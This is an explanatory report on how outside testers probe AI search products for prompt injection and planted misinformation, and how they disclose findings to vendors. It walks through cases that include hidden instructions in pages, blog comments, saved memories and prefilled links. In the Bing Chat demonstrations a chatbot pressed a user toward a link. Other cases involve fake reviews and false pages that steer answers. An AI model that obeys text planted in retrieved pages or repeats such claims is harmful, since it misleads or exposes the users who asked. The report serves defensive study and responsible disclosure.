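# Testing AI search products for weaknesses and reporting them to their makers

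## How AI search products work and where outsiders can influence them

An AI search product is a consumer service in which a large language model finds web pages and writes an answer from them. The best-known examples are Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, ChatGPT search, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. Because these products give the user a finished answer instead of a list of links to read, as a conventional search engine does, the people who wrote the underlying pages have some influence over what the user is told. Neither the user nor the vendor (the company that runs the product) knows most of these people.

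Some strangers will abuse that influence. Independent testers (academics, security firms, journalists, consumer groups and anyone else outside the vendor) try to find out how far the abuse could go. Their work is a form of red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail to learn how it fails. To follow it, readers need a rough idea of how the product turns a question into an answer.

### From question to answer

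OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a help page for users, gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks ChatGPT, "what's the latest on the development of drugs that target CCR8 for cancer?" ChatGPT typically rewrites the question as a shorter query, such as "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", and sends that to a search partner. After processing the first results, it may send a narrower query, such as "CHS-114 conference 2025". The researcher never mentioned CHS-114, so the name presumably came from the first results. If so, text on the retrieved pages influenced what ChatGPT searched for next.

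The user's data can affect the query too. If ChatGPT has saved that a user is vegan and lives in San Francisco, it may turn a request for nearby restaurants into a search for good vegan restaurants in that city.

Other vendors describe similar steps. Microsoft (2026) says in its transparency note that Copilot first runs the user's prompt through classifiers, smaller models that flag harmful content, and then determines whether the request needs material from the web. If so, Copilot generates a short query and sends it to Bing. Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode may split one question into several related searches, a technique that Google's *AI features and your website* calls "query fan-out". Google says this lets it show a wider and more diverse set of links than a classic search would. The additional searches probably also give an obscure page more chances to match.

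A page has to meet few requirements to be considered for AI search results. Google requires that the page be in its index and eligible to appear in ordinary search with a snippet (the short extract under a link), and it has no further technical requirements for its AI features. OpenAI asks site owners to let its crawler access their sites. Both companies then rank the pages they find, and neither guarantees placement. Ranking systems look for relevant and useful pages, but a hostile page can be both. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025), a security company's report, notes that the scores search engines give to pages "are not security boundaries".

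Tenable's researchers also worked out, by experimenting from the outside, how ChatGPT handled search results at the time. It received a list of sites with snippets, answered from the snippets where it could, and otherwise opened some of the pages. A second model, which identified itself as SearchGPT, opened them without access to the user's saved memories or the rest of the conversation. This seems a sensible precaution, since a hostile page would not directly reach the model that had access to private information. However, SearchGPT's output was added to the conversation that the main model processed, so text from a page could still reach the main model that way.

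Next, the product assembles the model's input. Microsoft said in 2024 that its product, then named Copilot in Bing, sent the language model the user's prompt, the recent conversation, the "metaprompt" and the top search results. The metaprompt, now more often called the "system prompt" or "system message", contains the vendor's standing instructions, such as replying in the user's language. For the question about CCR8, the model would receive OpenAI's instructions, the researcher's question and extracts from several pages about cancer drugs. Those pages might include one from a journal and one from someone with shares to sell.

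The model then writes an answer with links to its sources. The links help users check the answer, but they do not guarantee that the sources support it. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and Microsoft warns that Copilot may misrepresent even high-quality pages.

### Where a stranger's text gets in

Web pages are the most obvious way for outsiders to influence AI search, and an attacker does not need to own a popular one. Tenable's researchers built small sites on niche subjects, including one about a team of their own that they named the LLM Ninjas, and waited for the search index to pick them up. When they asked ChatGPT about the team, it drew on the site and followed an instruction they had placed there. The test showed that a planted page can take over an answer, but hardly any other page could have competed for that question, so it did not show that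 a planted page can outrank established sites on a question many people ask.

Attackers can also add text to pages they don't own. Tenable got instructions to SearchGPT through a blog's comment section. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of an apartment listing whose text makes the model recommend that apartment regardless of the user's preferences.

People are already trying this outside the laboratory. In April 2026, Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* summarised two scans of the public web, one by Google and one by the security company Forcepoint. Both found pages with instructions aimed at AI systems. Many were pranks or harmless requests, but others tried to manipulate search results, steal data or trigger payments. Google counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Neither company found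 a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, and the counts do not measure how many of the planted instructions worked.

A link can contain a prewritten query. ChatGPT accepts a question as part of a web address, and in 2025 it submitted that question as soon as the page opened. Anyone who clicked a stranger's link could therefore send that stranger's prompt from their own account. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) records that OpenAI added protections against automatic submission after Tenable reported the problem.

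Search history is a less obvious route. Google's assistant Gemini had a feature that tailored its replies using people's past Google searches. Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model* (2025) describes how a malicious web page could make a visitor's browser run searches that Google then logged as the visitor's own. When the visitor later used Gemini, the model treated the wording of those searches as instructions. Google rolled back the vulnerable model.

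Finally, there are saved memories, the notes a product keeps about a user from one conversation to the next. Tenable found that ChatGPT's memories sit alongside the system prompt, and its *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* reports that an instruction in a comment section could be saved as a memory. An anonymous commenter on a blog could therefore get a sentence placed beside the vendor's own instructions.

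### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from page text

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and produces its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token. The vendor can put labels around the page text to mark it as material to read and not to obey, but the labels are themselves tokens in the same sequence. Nothing in the model's architecture forces it to treat the labeled text differently.

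David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. A recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV. If the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, the model may follow that sentence as an instruction, even though it was supposed to treat the CV as data.

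Older systems had the same problem of confusing data with commands. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares it to the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could operate the switches by whistling the right tones. AT&T fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an ordinary form field. Programmers can prevent this by passing commands and values to the database separately, so that it never runs a value as a command. Today's language models have no equivalent separate channel for commands.

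A clean separation is also hard to define for a search product. Honest web pages are full of instructions (preheat the oven, restart the router), and users often want the model to use them. Whether a sentence on a page is a helpful step or an attempted hijacking depends on what the user wanted and who the sentence was written for, and the model has to infer both from the text.

Vendors and researchers have partial defences. OpenAI trains its models to give trusted instructions priority over untrusted ones and runs monitors that look for attacks. *SearchInject* (2026) proposes an earlier check, a rule that decides which retrieved pages enter the model's input. These measures can lower the odds that an attack works. David C objects that the measures which act on the model impose a distinction on a technology that does not contain it. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate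 prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection. He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant with powers of its own that outsiders can always, with some effort, manipulate into misusing them. On that view, the sensible course is to limit what the assistant can do.

OpenAI's public position is close to his. The company describes the problem as long-term, and *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas...* (Nolan, 2025) reported its view that some of these attacks are likely here to stay.

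### Injections, jailbreaks and ordinary mistakes

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction although its operator or user did not mean it as one. The term dates from 2022, and people use it for different things. Asking who supplied the text and who is harmed if it works helps to tell them apart.

| | Who supplies the text | Who is usually harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user, who tries to override the vendor's instructions | The vendor, for example when the model reveals its system prompt |
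| Jailbreak | The user, who wants content that the model's rules forbid | Third parties, if the user puts the content to bad use |
| Indirect prompt injection | Someone else, through material that the model processes, such as a web page | The user, who asked an innocent question |
| Plain factual error | Nobody with hostile intent | The user, or a person whom the answer describes falsely |

Jailbreaks and direct injections overlap, and many writers treat a jailbreak as one kind of direct injection. Direct and indirect injection are easier to tell apart. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that an indirect injection requires no access to the conversation. The attacker only has to place text somewhere the model will find it. Vendors may define prompt injection more narrowly than this report does. OpenAI's definition covers only text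 from a third party, so it excludes a user who persuades ChatGPT to break its own rules.

Some cases do not fit neatly into the table. The ready-made link puts its text in the user's input box, as a direct injection would, but a stranger wrote the text and the user is harmed. A planted page can also mislead by stating something false, without giving the model any instructions. A tester who did not plant the page may then struggle to tell the resulting answer from an ordinary mistake.

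### The first demonstrations on Bing Chat

Until early 2023, most work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) examined attacks by other people, which they named indirect prompt injection. They sorted the possible harms into categories borrowed from computer security, including fraud, data theft, malware and manipulated content.

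They then tried the attacks, partly on mock applications they had built and partly on Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4-based search chatbot and the forerunner of Copilot. Microsoft's Edge browser could show Bing Chat in a sidebar, where it had access to the page the user had open. The researchers put instructions in the hidden comments of web pages stored on their own computers, opened the pages and chatted with Bing Chat. They put nothing on the public web, so no bystander could encounter the attacks.

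Bing Chat followed planted instructions in several demonstrations. It denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, disparaged the *New York Times* as a source and told a user that they had won a gift card. In one session, a researcher posed as a journalist and asked about the weather. The chatbot steered the conversation to the journalist's work, obtained a name and then pressed the journalist to follow a link with a code made from that name. The planted instructions were to persuade the user without raising suspicion, but they did not specify how. Bing Chat also accepted jailbreak text from a page, although it ended the session when a user typed the same kind of text.

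The paper gives no success rates because Greshake and colleagues thought them too hard to measure in open-ended conversations, but it reports that their prompts often worked on the first attempt. The sidebar method also skipped retrieval, because the researchers opened the hostile page themselves. It therefore did not show whether such a page could reach someone who had only asked a question, which remained unknown until later tests such as Tenable's.

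Greshake and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft before publishing. They called it a "grey area" whether they had found a new vulnerability, since people already knew that prompts could sway these models. Vendors and testers still argue over similar questions.

### The vocabulary of reporting

Three terms from general security come up when testers report findings to vendors. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports of flaws, under rules each vendor sets. Triage is the vendor's first assessment of whether a report is valid, how severe the flaw is and which team should deal with it. Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately and publishing it only after the vendor has had time to act.

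The log in Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* shows the usual sequence from report to fix. Tenable reported the flaw to Google on April 16, 2025, and Google classified it as an "Abuse Risk" the next day. Google assigned a severity level on June 5, paid a bounty on June 12 and announced a fix on June 18. A day later, Tenable retried the attack and could no longer reproduce it.

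## Planning a test: the question, permission and protection of bystanders

Tenable knew how to report a flaw, and Google recognised this one within a day. Many outside testers have less experience with vendors' rules, and some look for problems that don't resemble security flaws. Before they start, testers need to decide what they are trying to show, check whether they are allowed to test for it, and plan how to avoid harming anyone.

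### Who tests, and what they gain

Almost all outside testers have the same access as the public and can only type questions and read answers. Some academics get more. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes programmes that give selected researchers deeper access or free credits, but reports that applicants without contacts at the company may never get a reply. OpenAI also commissions work from a network of vetted red-teamers, some of whom take part for as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

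Academics mainly gain publications from testing, and new attacks that work on several products are easier to publish. Journalists want a story and consumer groups want evidence for a campaign, so both tend to ask the questions ordinary people ask about health, money or shopping. This helps them find harms that the public will recognise, but one alarming screenshot doesn't show how often the product gives that answer.

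Bounty hunters work for money, and Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers up to $30,000 for a report. Google offers similar sums, and by October 2025 it had paid more than $430,000 for reports on its AI products, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Both companies generally pay only the first person to report a flaw, which rewards speed, and neither pays for reports of answers that are merely false. A bounty hunter therefore has little reason to check whether a product gives the wrong dose for a medicine. Academics at public universities have less to gain than other hunters, because Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* require a public-sector tester's bounty to go to the employer.

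Security firms have the most obvious commercial interest. A firm that sells AI security benefits when customers worry about AI, and publishing a finding also advertises its researchers. This doesn't make the finding wrong, but readers should check whether the firm states the test conditions, reports how many attempts failed and includes the vendor's response. Tenable's log of the Gemini case records a bounty and a fix. This is Tenable's own account, but Google could easily have disputed either claim if it were false.

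### Writing the threat model in one line

A threat model describes the attack that a test is meant to represent. For AI search, one line is usually enough to say what the attacker controls, what the victim does and what harm follows. OpenAI (2026) uses much the same form in the rules of its Safety Bug Bounty, a programme for abuse and safety risks. One kind of qualifying report describes an attacker's text that hijacks a victim's agent (a product that can take actions for its user) and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's data. The attack must work at least half the time, which testers can establish only by repeating it.

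A tester studying steered shopping recommendations might describe the attack this way: "The attacker controls one public web page about travel kettles. A shopper asks for a good travel kettle. The answer recommends the attacker's kettle because of text on that page, and the shopper buys a worse kettle."

Each part of the question restricts the test. The attacker controls one page, so the tester can't also type something into the shopper's chat. The shopper asks for a kettle without naming a brand. If the tester named an invented brand, the planted page would have almost no competition, as with Tenable's LLM Ninjas. The words "because of" mean that the tester also needs answers from before the page existed, or answers to a comparable question that the page doesn't affect. The test can show that the recommendation changed, but that the shopper would then buy the product remains an assumption.

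Sellers have always praised their own products, and a search product that repeats their claims may be giving them too much weight without having been hijacked. No test design will remove this ambiguity from the kettle example. Testers should decide in advance whether their page will contain instructions to the model or only claims about the kettle, since vendors may treat the two very differently.

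The second example is a leak of a user's location: "The attacker controls a public web page; a user whose location is available to the product asks a question that leads it to that page; the attacker learns the location."

Testers most easily get the last part wrong. If the answer mentions the user's city on the user's own screen, nobody else has learned anything, and the product may just be looking for nearby restaurants. The tester has to show that the location reached a place the attacker can read, such as a server the tester runs for this purpose. The line should also specify whether the attacker gets a city or a street address, and whether the user has to click anything. Google reduces its rewards when an attack needs significant interaction from the victim, and it judges a report by the impact the tester demonstrated, not by what might have been possible.

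Jailbreaks, for example, don't fit the format because the attacker and the user are the same person, so there is no obvious victim to name. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* says the company leaves jailbreaks out of its bounty programme partly because they typically affect only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess.

### Permission and its limits

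People who use an AI search product accept its terms of service, which usually include an acceptable use policy. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of what red-teamers do, such as jailbreaking a model or bypassing its guardrails. They also knew of four companies, including OpenAI, that had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised images. Repeated suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions.

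Testers may also face lawsuits. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows companies to sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits over bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. Courts have not settled how either law applies to adversarial prompts. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't prevent a company from suing. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer at the bug bounty platform HackerOne, told CyberScoop that the policy also doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. The department's definition of good-faith research refers to testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability", and a false answer about a medicine may not count as either.

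A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal or account action against good-faith testing within its rules. Most vendors' clauses protect testers more strongly from legal action than from action against their accounts.

Microsoft has a detailed clause in which it promises not to sue testers or report them to the police for accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty terms. It treats research within those terms as authorised under both US laws and waives conflicting site policies for that research. In its testing rules, Microsoft encourages attempts to bypass the restrictions in a system prompt. However, Microsoft alone decides whether a violation was in good faith, and it can still suspend accounts. It is also unclear how far the clause protects someone who tests for false answers, because the clause covers "security research" and Microsoft's bounty excludes issues with content.

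Microsoft can't make promises for anyone else. This matters more for AI search than for most software, because an attack often starts on a website that the vendor doesn't own. Suppose a tester posts instructions in the comment section of a stranger's blog to see whether Copilot follows them. Microsoft's clause gives the tester no protection against the blog's owner or the company that hosts it.

OpenAI's safe harbour explicitly covers research on "model issues", which include jailbreaks and hallucinations, even though its security bounty doesn't pay for them. OpenAI added protection for academic safety research after reading an early draft of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues. Testers must follow its rules and keep vulnerability details confidential until OpenAI authorises publication, which it aims to do within 90 days. OpenAI withdraws the protection from anyone who uses threats to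 get a response. SecurityWeek reports that the newer Safety Bug Bounty follows the same rules with some additions.

Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. Google says this allows journalists, academics and security researchers to report vulnerabilities through the feedback buttons in its products as well as through its bounty programme. A tester can use the exception to argue that a prompt didn't break the policy, but Google doesn't promise not to sue, either in the exception or in its general bounty rules. In those rules, Google also warns that it might not restore an account it disables because of testing.

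Of these three vendors, Microsoft and OpenAI offer an explicit safe harbour in 2026 and Google offers a narrower exception. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found safe harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies on its platform can adopt. It covers research on how AI systems behave, including unintended outputs and safety bypasses. A separate HackerOne safe harbour covers research on conventional flaws, and a company can adopt either or both. HackerOne argues that a company should not decide alone what counts as good faith, or withdraw protection afterwards. HackerOne sells testing services, so it would benefit if more companies invited testers in.

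### The case for a broader safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues argue that strict terms of service deter researchers but not criminals, who ignore them. Researchers who depend on their accounts for other work may avoid the riskiest topics or share their findings only with friends. They also argue that companies' own tests don't make up for this lost research, because outsiders usually can't reproduce the results and the company chooses which outsiders to invite.

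"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies make two commitments to testers. A legal safe harbour would protect testers from civil suits if they follow the vendor's disclosure rules, and someone other than the vendor would have a say in whether they acted in good faith. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Neither would protect testers from criminal prosecution, because companies cannot waive criminal law. For example, asking an image generator for illegal images can be a crime even for research.

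The evidence for the deterrent effect is thin. It comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that this leaves out people who gave up on such research altogether. It shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) similarly found that no major foundation model developer's policies offered comprehensive protection at the time.

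Vendors have reasons for their limits. A tester who probes for a data leak looks much like a thief, and Microsoft reserves the right to interrupt an attack even during a valid test. Confidentiality rules give the vendor time to protect customers before others copy the attack. Google also says that there may be infinitely many jailbreaks and that it struggles to tell new ones from duplicates. That is a reason not to pay for each jailbreak, but it doesn't justify forbidding people from looking for them. OpenAI's policy protects this research without paying for it.

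Longpre and colleagues respond that protection would depend on what testers did, which a court or reviewer can judge afterwards, so someone who stole data could not escape by claiming to be a researcher. This seems right for lawsuits but works less well for account suspensions, because the vendor has to decide whether to block someone while the suspicious activity is still going on. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could vouch for testers in advance, or that vendors could offer an independent appeal after a suspension. For AI search, the appeal may be more useful, because approved researchers might get a special connection to the model without the search index, filters and personal data that shape what the public sees.

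### Protecting bystanders in a live test

The safest tests, like Greshake and colleagues' test of Bing Chat, stay off the public web, but they can't show whether the search system would find a hostile page. Anyone who wants to test retrieval has to publish something, and real users may then come across it.

Testers can reduce the risk in several ways:

- **Accounts.** Use only accounts created for the test, with one playing the victim where necessary. Google recommends a dedicated account, partly because the tester could lose it.
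- **Subjects.** Invent the people, companies and products, and check that the names don't already belong to someone. A false claim about an imaginary kettle can't damage a real manufacturer.
- **Effects.** Choose a harmless sign of success, such as an unusual word in the answer. A page that gives dangerous medical advice could hurt a reader even if the test fails.
- **Data.** Give the victim account a fake address and fake memories. If someone else's data appears anyway, stop, report it and delete all copies, as both OpenAI and Microsoft require.
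- **Websites.** Publish on a site that the tester controls. To test comments, build a blog and comment on it.
- **Clean-up.** Take the pages down afterwards, ask search engines to remove them, and delete any memories the test created. Keep a private copy so that the vendor can reproduce the result.

Some of these precautions make the test less realistic. An invented product, for example, has few competing pages. A notice that the page is a test protects human readers, but the model may read it too and behave differently. Google also asks testers not to use "black hat SEO", meaning deceptive methods of raising a page's search ranking. A tester who complies can't find out how much further an attacker using those methods would get.

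Testers should also stop once they have shown that the flaw exists. Microsoft prohibits any use of a vulnerability beyond an initial proof of concept. In the location example, one fake address arriving at the tester's server is enough proof.

### What a black-box tester cannot see

In a black-box test, the tester sees the product's inputs and outputs but not the steps between them. Suppose the planted kettle page has no effect. The search engine may not have indexed the page, or may have ranked it too low. A filter may have removed it, the extract sent to the model may have left out the important sentence, or the model may have received the instruction but not followed it. Only the last would be evidence that the model itself resists the attack. A link to the page in the answer suggests that retrieval worked, but a missing link proves little because citations can be incomplete.

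Refusals are similarly ambiguous. Longpre and colleagues note that outsiders often can't tell whether a filter blocked the question, the model declined to answer or the interface cut off the response. The cause matters for the next step because a filter that recognises one phrase may miss another.

The product can also change without notice. Google says closely related models can answer the same question in subtly different ways, and that changes in fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a model's behaviour) can make a problem disappear and later return. A tester who repeats a test a week later may therefore be using a different system under the same name.

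Because of personalisation, a result from the tester's everyday account may not apply to anyone else. A new account with no history gives a cleaner comparison, but it is unlike most real users' accounts. Testing both helps show whether the result depends on the user's history.

Testers can't remove these uncertainties, but they can record the date, country, account settings, displayed model name and full conversation, and repeat the test. This also helps the vendor, whose staff can have trouble reproducing a problem even with a well-written report and a video. Google says that when staff can't reproduce a problem, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour occurs about once in a hundred attempts.

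## Testing whether planted web pages change the answers

Outsiders can't see how an AI search product produces an answer, so they publish a page and ask the product about its subject. They then check whether the answer differs from the one they got without the page, though working out why it differs takes more care.

### The procedure

The tester first invents a subject, such as a brand of travel kettle, and checks that nobody uses the name. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked up their invented names on several search engines before building any websites for their study of seven products, *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines* (later retitled *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*). Because no other page mentions the kettle, anything the product writes about it either came from the planted page or was made up by the model.

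To tell these apart, the tester should ask the questions once before publishing anything. Ideally, the product will say that it found nothing. If it describes the kettle anyway, the tester knows that it makes up details about unknown brands, so similar details in later answers aren't proof. It also helps to include a fact on the page that a model is unlikely to guess, such as an odd capacity.

Next, the tester publishes the page and waits for the search engine to index it. In the BBC test described below, the answers changed within a day, but other pages may take longer. The tester can roughly check whether the page has been indexed by searching for its exact title in the ordinary search engine.

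The questions should be ones a shopper who has never heard of the page might ask. They shouldn't include the page's address, because the test would then skip retrieval, as the Bing Chat demonstrations did. Asking the questions can be slow, because Google prohibits automated queries to its search engine without permission, and Luo and colleagues had to record their results by hand because the products offered no interface for automated web searches.

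### Why an answer changed

If the arbitrary fact appears in the answer only after the page is indexed, the page almost certainly caused the change. But it could have done so in several ways, which need different fixes.

A planted page may contain instructions that are addressed to the model and hidden from human visitors. Or it may state something false in plain view, without giving any instructions. A model that repeats the false claim is then doing what the vendor built it to do, which is to summarise what it finds. The website may also show crawlers (the programs that collect pages for search engines) something different from what people see, which the search industry calls cloaking. Google gives the example of a site that shows search engines a page about travel destinations and shows users a page about discount drugs. A cloaked page can carry either instructions or false claims.

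Testers can separate these causes by preparing several versions of the same page:

| Version of the page | What a visitor sees | What a changed answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A neutral description with mixed reviews | This is the version to compare the others with |
| Open false claims | Invented praise | The product trusts claims that nothing else supports |
| Hidden false claims | The plain version | The product uses text that no visitor can see |
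| Hidden instructions | The plain version | The model follows instructions from a page |
| Cloaked | The plain version | The product relies on a page that people don't receive |

Publishing all of these for the same kettle would be a mistake, because the product might retrieve several and mix them. Instead, the tester can invent a separate but similar kettle for each version, or change a single page and wait for the search engine to revisit it.

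### Hidden text

The *Guardian* used several of these versions in December 2024, when ChatGPT search was available only to paying customers. According to heise online's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*, the newspaper built a page that looked like a product review site and asked ChatGPT about a camera reviewed there.

Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Manipulated With Hidden Instructions* reports that ChatGPT read the reviews on an ordinary page and returned a normal assessment. When the page contained hidden instructions to be favourable, the assessment was always entirely positive, even if the visible reviews were negative. In another test, hidden fake positive reviews influenced the summary even though the page contained no instructions.

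This is a better test than a single screenshot because comparing the results with those for the ordinary page shows that the hidden text changed the answer. The fake reviews changed it without containing any instructions, so a defence that recognised and removed commands would have left them in place.

However, neither account gives the number of attempts behind "always", and the *Guardian* sent ChatGPT to the page instead of waiting for ChatGPT to find it. Results from Luo and colleagues suggest that pointing a product at a page can make it use material that it would otherwise have left out. They asked ChatGPT directly about 53 malicious web addresses that it had previously listed among its sources but left out of its answers. This time, ChatGPT included 34 of the addresses in its answers, 18 of those without a warning.

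A page with hidden text might also fail to appear in the search results. Roger Montti, who wrote the Search Engine Journal article, presumes that Bing excludes such pages from its index, which should give ChatGPT search some protection. He adds that cloaking might get around this, and Tenable later reported a site that showed Bing a harmless page and ChatGPT's crawler a different one.

Jacob Larsen, a security researcher whom the *Guardian* consulted, saw a high risk that people would build websites purely to manipulate chatbots. He also thought OpenAI could solve part of the problem.

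### False claims in plain view

Early in 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tried a simpler test after receiving a tip that companies were influencing AI answers just by publishing articles on their own websites. As he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he posted an article on his personal site that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited an invented contest in South Dakota. The other contestants were either fictional or real reporters who had let him use their names.

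Germain spent 20 minutes writing the article, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Within a day, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews were repeating the story, as was ChatGPT, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Nothing in his account suggests he used hidden text or instructions.

Unlike the *Guardian*'s test, this one included the search step. Germain also wrote an article about invented traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. His interviewer, Kendra Pierre-Louis, searched for them during the recording and got an AI Overview that described two by name. This is useful confirmation because someone else ran the search at a later date. But both of Germain's subjects, like the LLM Ninjas, had almost no competing pages.

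Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to repeat the test by publishing an article that named her the winner of a later contest, in Paris. The product she tested (Germain couldn't remember whether it was Google or ChatGPT) still named Germain as champion. He thinks his claim had more support by then because his own BBC article and several blog posts had repeated it, even though the BBC article called it false. If he is right, reporting on a planted claim can strengthen it. Either way, a test on an invented subject is hard to repeat after publication because the subject is no longer obscure.

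Gizmodo later found that Google's answer no longer named any hot dog champions among technology journalists, and that ChatGPT had also stopped crediting Germain. An outsider can't tell whether the companies had blocked the claim or the products had found articles that debunked it. When Gizmodo pressed further, the AI Overview mentioned reports that fabricated blog posts had fooled AI systems, which suggests that the debunking articles played some part. A tester would have to plant a similar article on a new subject to check for a more general fix.

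Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew of the problem and were working on it. He says he also found that companies had influenced answers about health and personal finance, and that one answer about a medical product relied on a fake study the company had put online. These examples are more worrying than the one about hot dogs, but he doesn't estimate how common such cases are.

Luo and colleagues planted false pages with more dangerous content, which told software developers how to use a cryptocurrency platform that didn't exist. Developers who used the sample code would send their private access keys to the platform. Perplexity let users choose among several language models, and the researchers tried eight options. With every one, Perplexity reproduced the code without a warning and explained where to insert the key.

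In a second test, the researchers built a website about an invented database of species and, about three weeks later, an imitation of it at a similar address. The imitation claimed to be the official site and warned readers against the original. The original listed a fictional species as of "least concern" and the imitation listed it as critically endangered, so the researchers could tell which site an answer had drawn on. With all eight models, Perplexity identified the imitation as the authentic site and warned users about the original. Six of the models used only the imitation's content.

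All eight models relied on Perplexity's search system, so the experiment is closer to testing one product in eight ways than to testing eight products. Both websites were also new and unknown, so Perplexity had little evidence for choosing between them. A careful answer would have included that caveat, but the result doesn't show that an imitation could displace a well-known bank's website.

The researchers took some care to protect bystanders. Their servers could not receive anyone's keys, and every page displayed a warning that the site was only a demonstration. They put the warning in an image, which people could read but a system that extracts only the page's text would probably miss.

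### Instructions compared with misinformation

The live tests each tried only a few kinds of page on a few questions, so they can't show which kind is most dangerous. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in a simulation. They built 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: prompt injection, harmful output, advertising, bias and misinformation.

Each case began with an innocent question. The researchers fetched five real results from Google, added one misleading page that a language model had written, and gave all six to the model under test. Another model used a checklist to judge whether the answer contained the intended harm. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers more than 95% of the time. The researchers ran each case three times and never published the misleading pages on the web.

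The researchers chose the cases using a small model, Qwen3-8B. They kept a case only if Qwen3-8B gave the harmful answer with the misleading page and didn't give it without the page. Every case therefore includes the necessary comparison between answers with and without the page. However, every page in the set had already fooled one model, so the success rates (the share of runs in which the page had its intended effect) are probably higher than they would be for an arbitrary misleading page.

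Dong and colleagues tested 17 models, in up to three search systems that they ran themselves. The attack succeeded most often, 90.5% of the time, against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini in a basic system that searched for the user's exact words and passed on whatever it found. The rate fell to 77.8% when the same model could decide what to search for, and to 57.4% in a "deep research" system that split up the question and checked for gaps. The lowest rate they report was 4.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 choosing its own searches.

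Part of the improvement came from reading more pages. When GPT-4.1-mini was allowed up to nine searches but could stop whenever it chose, the attack still succeeded about 74% of the time. When the researchers forced it to use all nine, the rate fell to about 37%. More searches bring in more honest pages to weigh against the misleading one. They also cost the vendor more and make the user wait longer, so a quick AI summary may not get this protection.

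Prompt injection had a lower average success rate than the other risks, and misinformation had the highest. When GPT-5 chose its own searches, none of the injected instructions worked, but some of the other misleading pages still did. This fits the live tests, where false claims worked without any instructions. A plausible explanation is that vendors train models to ignore commands in web pages, whereas a false claim looks much like a true one. The model will therefore probably include it unless another source contradicts it.

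Dong and colleagues also tried two defences with the basic system. A warning in the model's instructions that some websites might be unreliable made little difference. A separate check, in which GPT-4.1-mini removed pages it judged unreliable before the system wrote its answer, cut the success rate roughly in half. The check caught only 44% of the misleading pages, mostly the obvious ones. Still, GPT-4.1-mini was much better at spotting bad pages when that was its only task than at ignoring them while it wrote an answer.

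A manipulated answer won't necessarily look worse to users. When models chose their own searches, a model scored how useful their answers appeared. The average was 92.2 out of 100 with the misleading page and 91.4 without it.

The simulation leaves out commercial AI search products because outsiders can't insert a page into their search results, although Dong and colleagues point out that a vendor's own staff could use the method. Because the simulation always gives the model the misleading page, the researchers describe their figures as a measure of susceptibility, not of how often real users get bad answers.

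They also found that, in a sample of 8,933 highly ranked search results from the real web, 4.3% came from content farms (sites that mass-produce shallow articles to earn advertising money) or similarly unreliable sites. When they let Qwen3-8B search the web for 1,000 health questions, its yes-or-no answer changed in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

### Hostile pages already on the web

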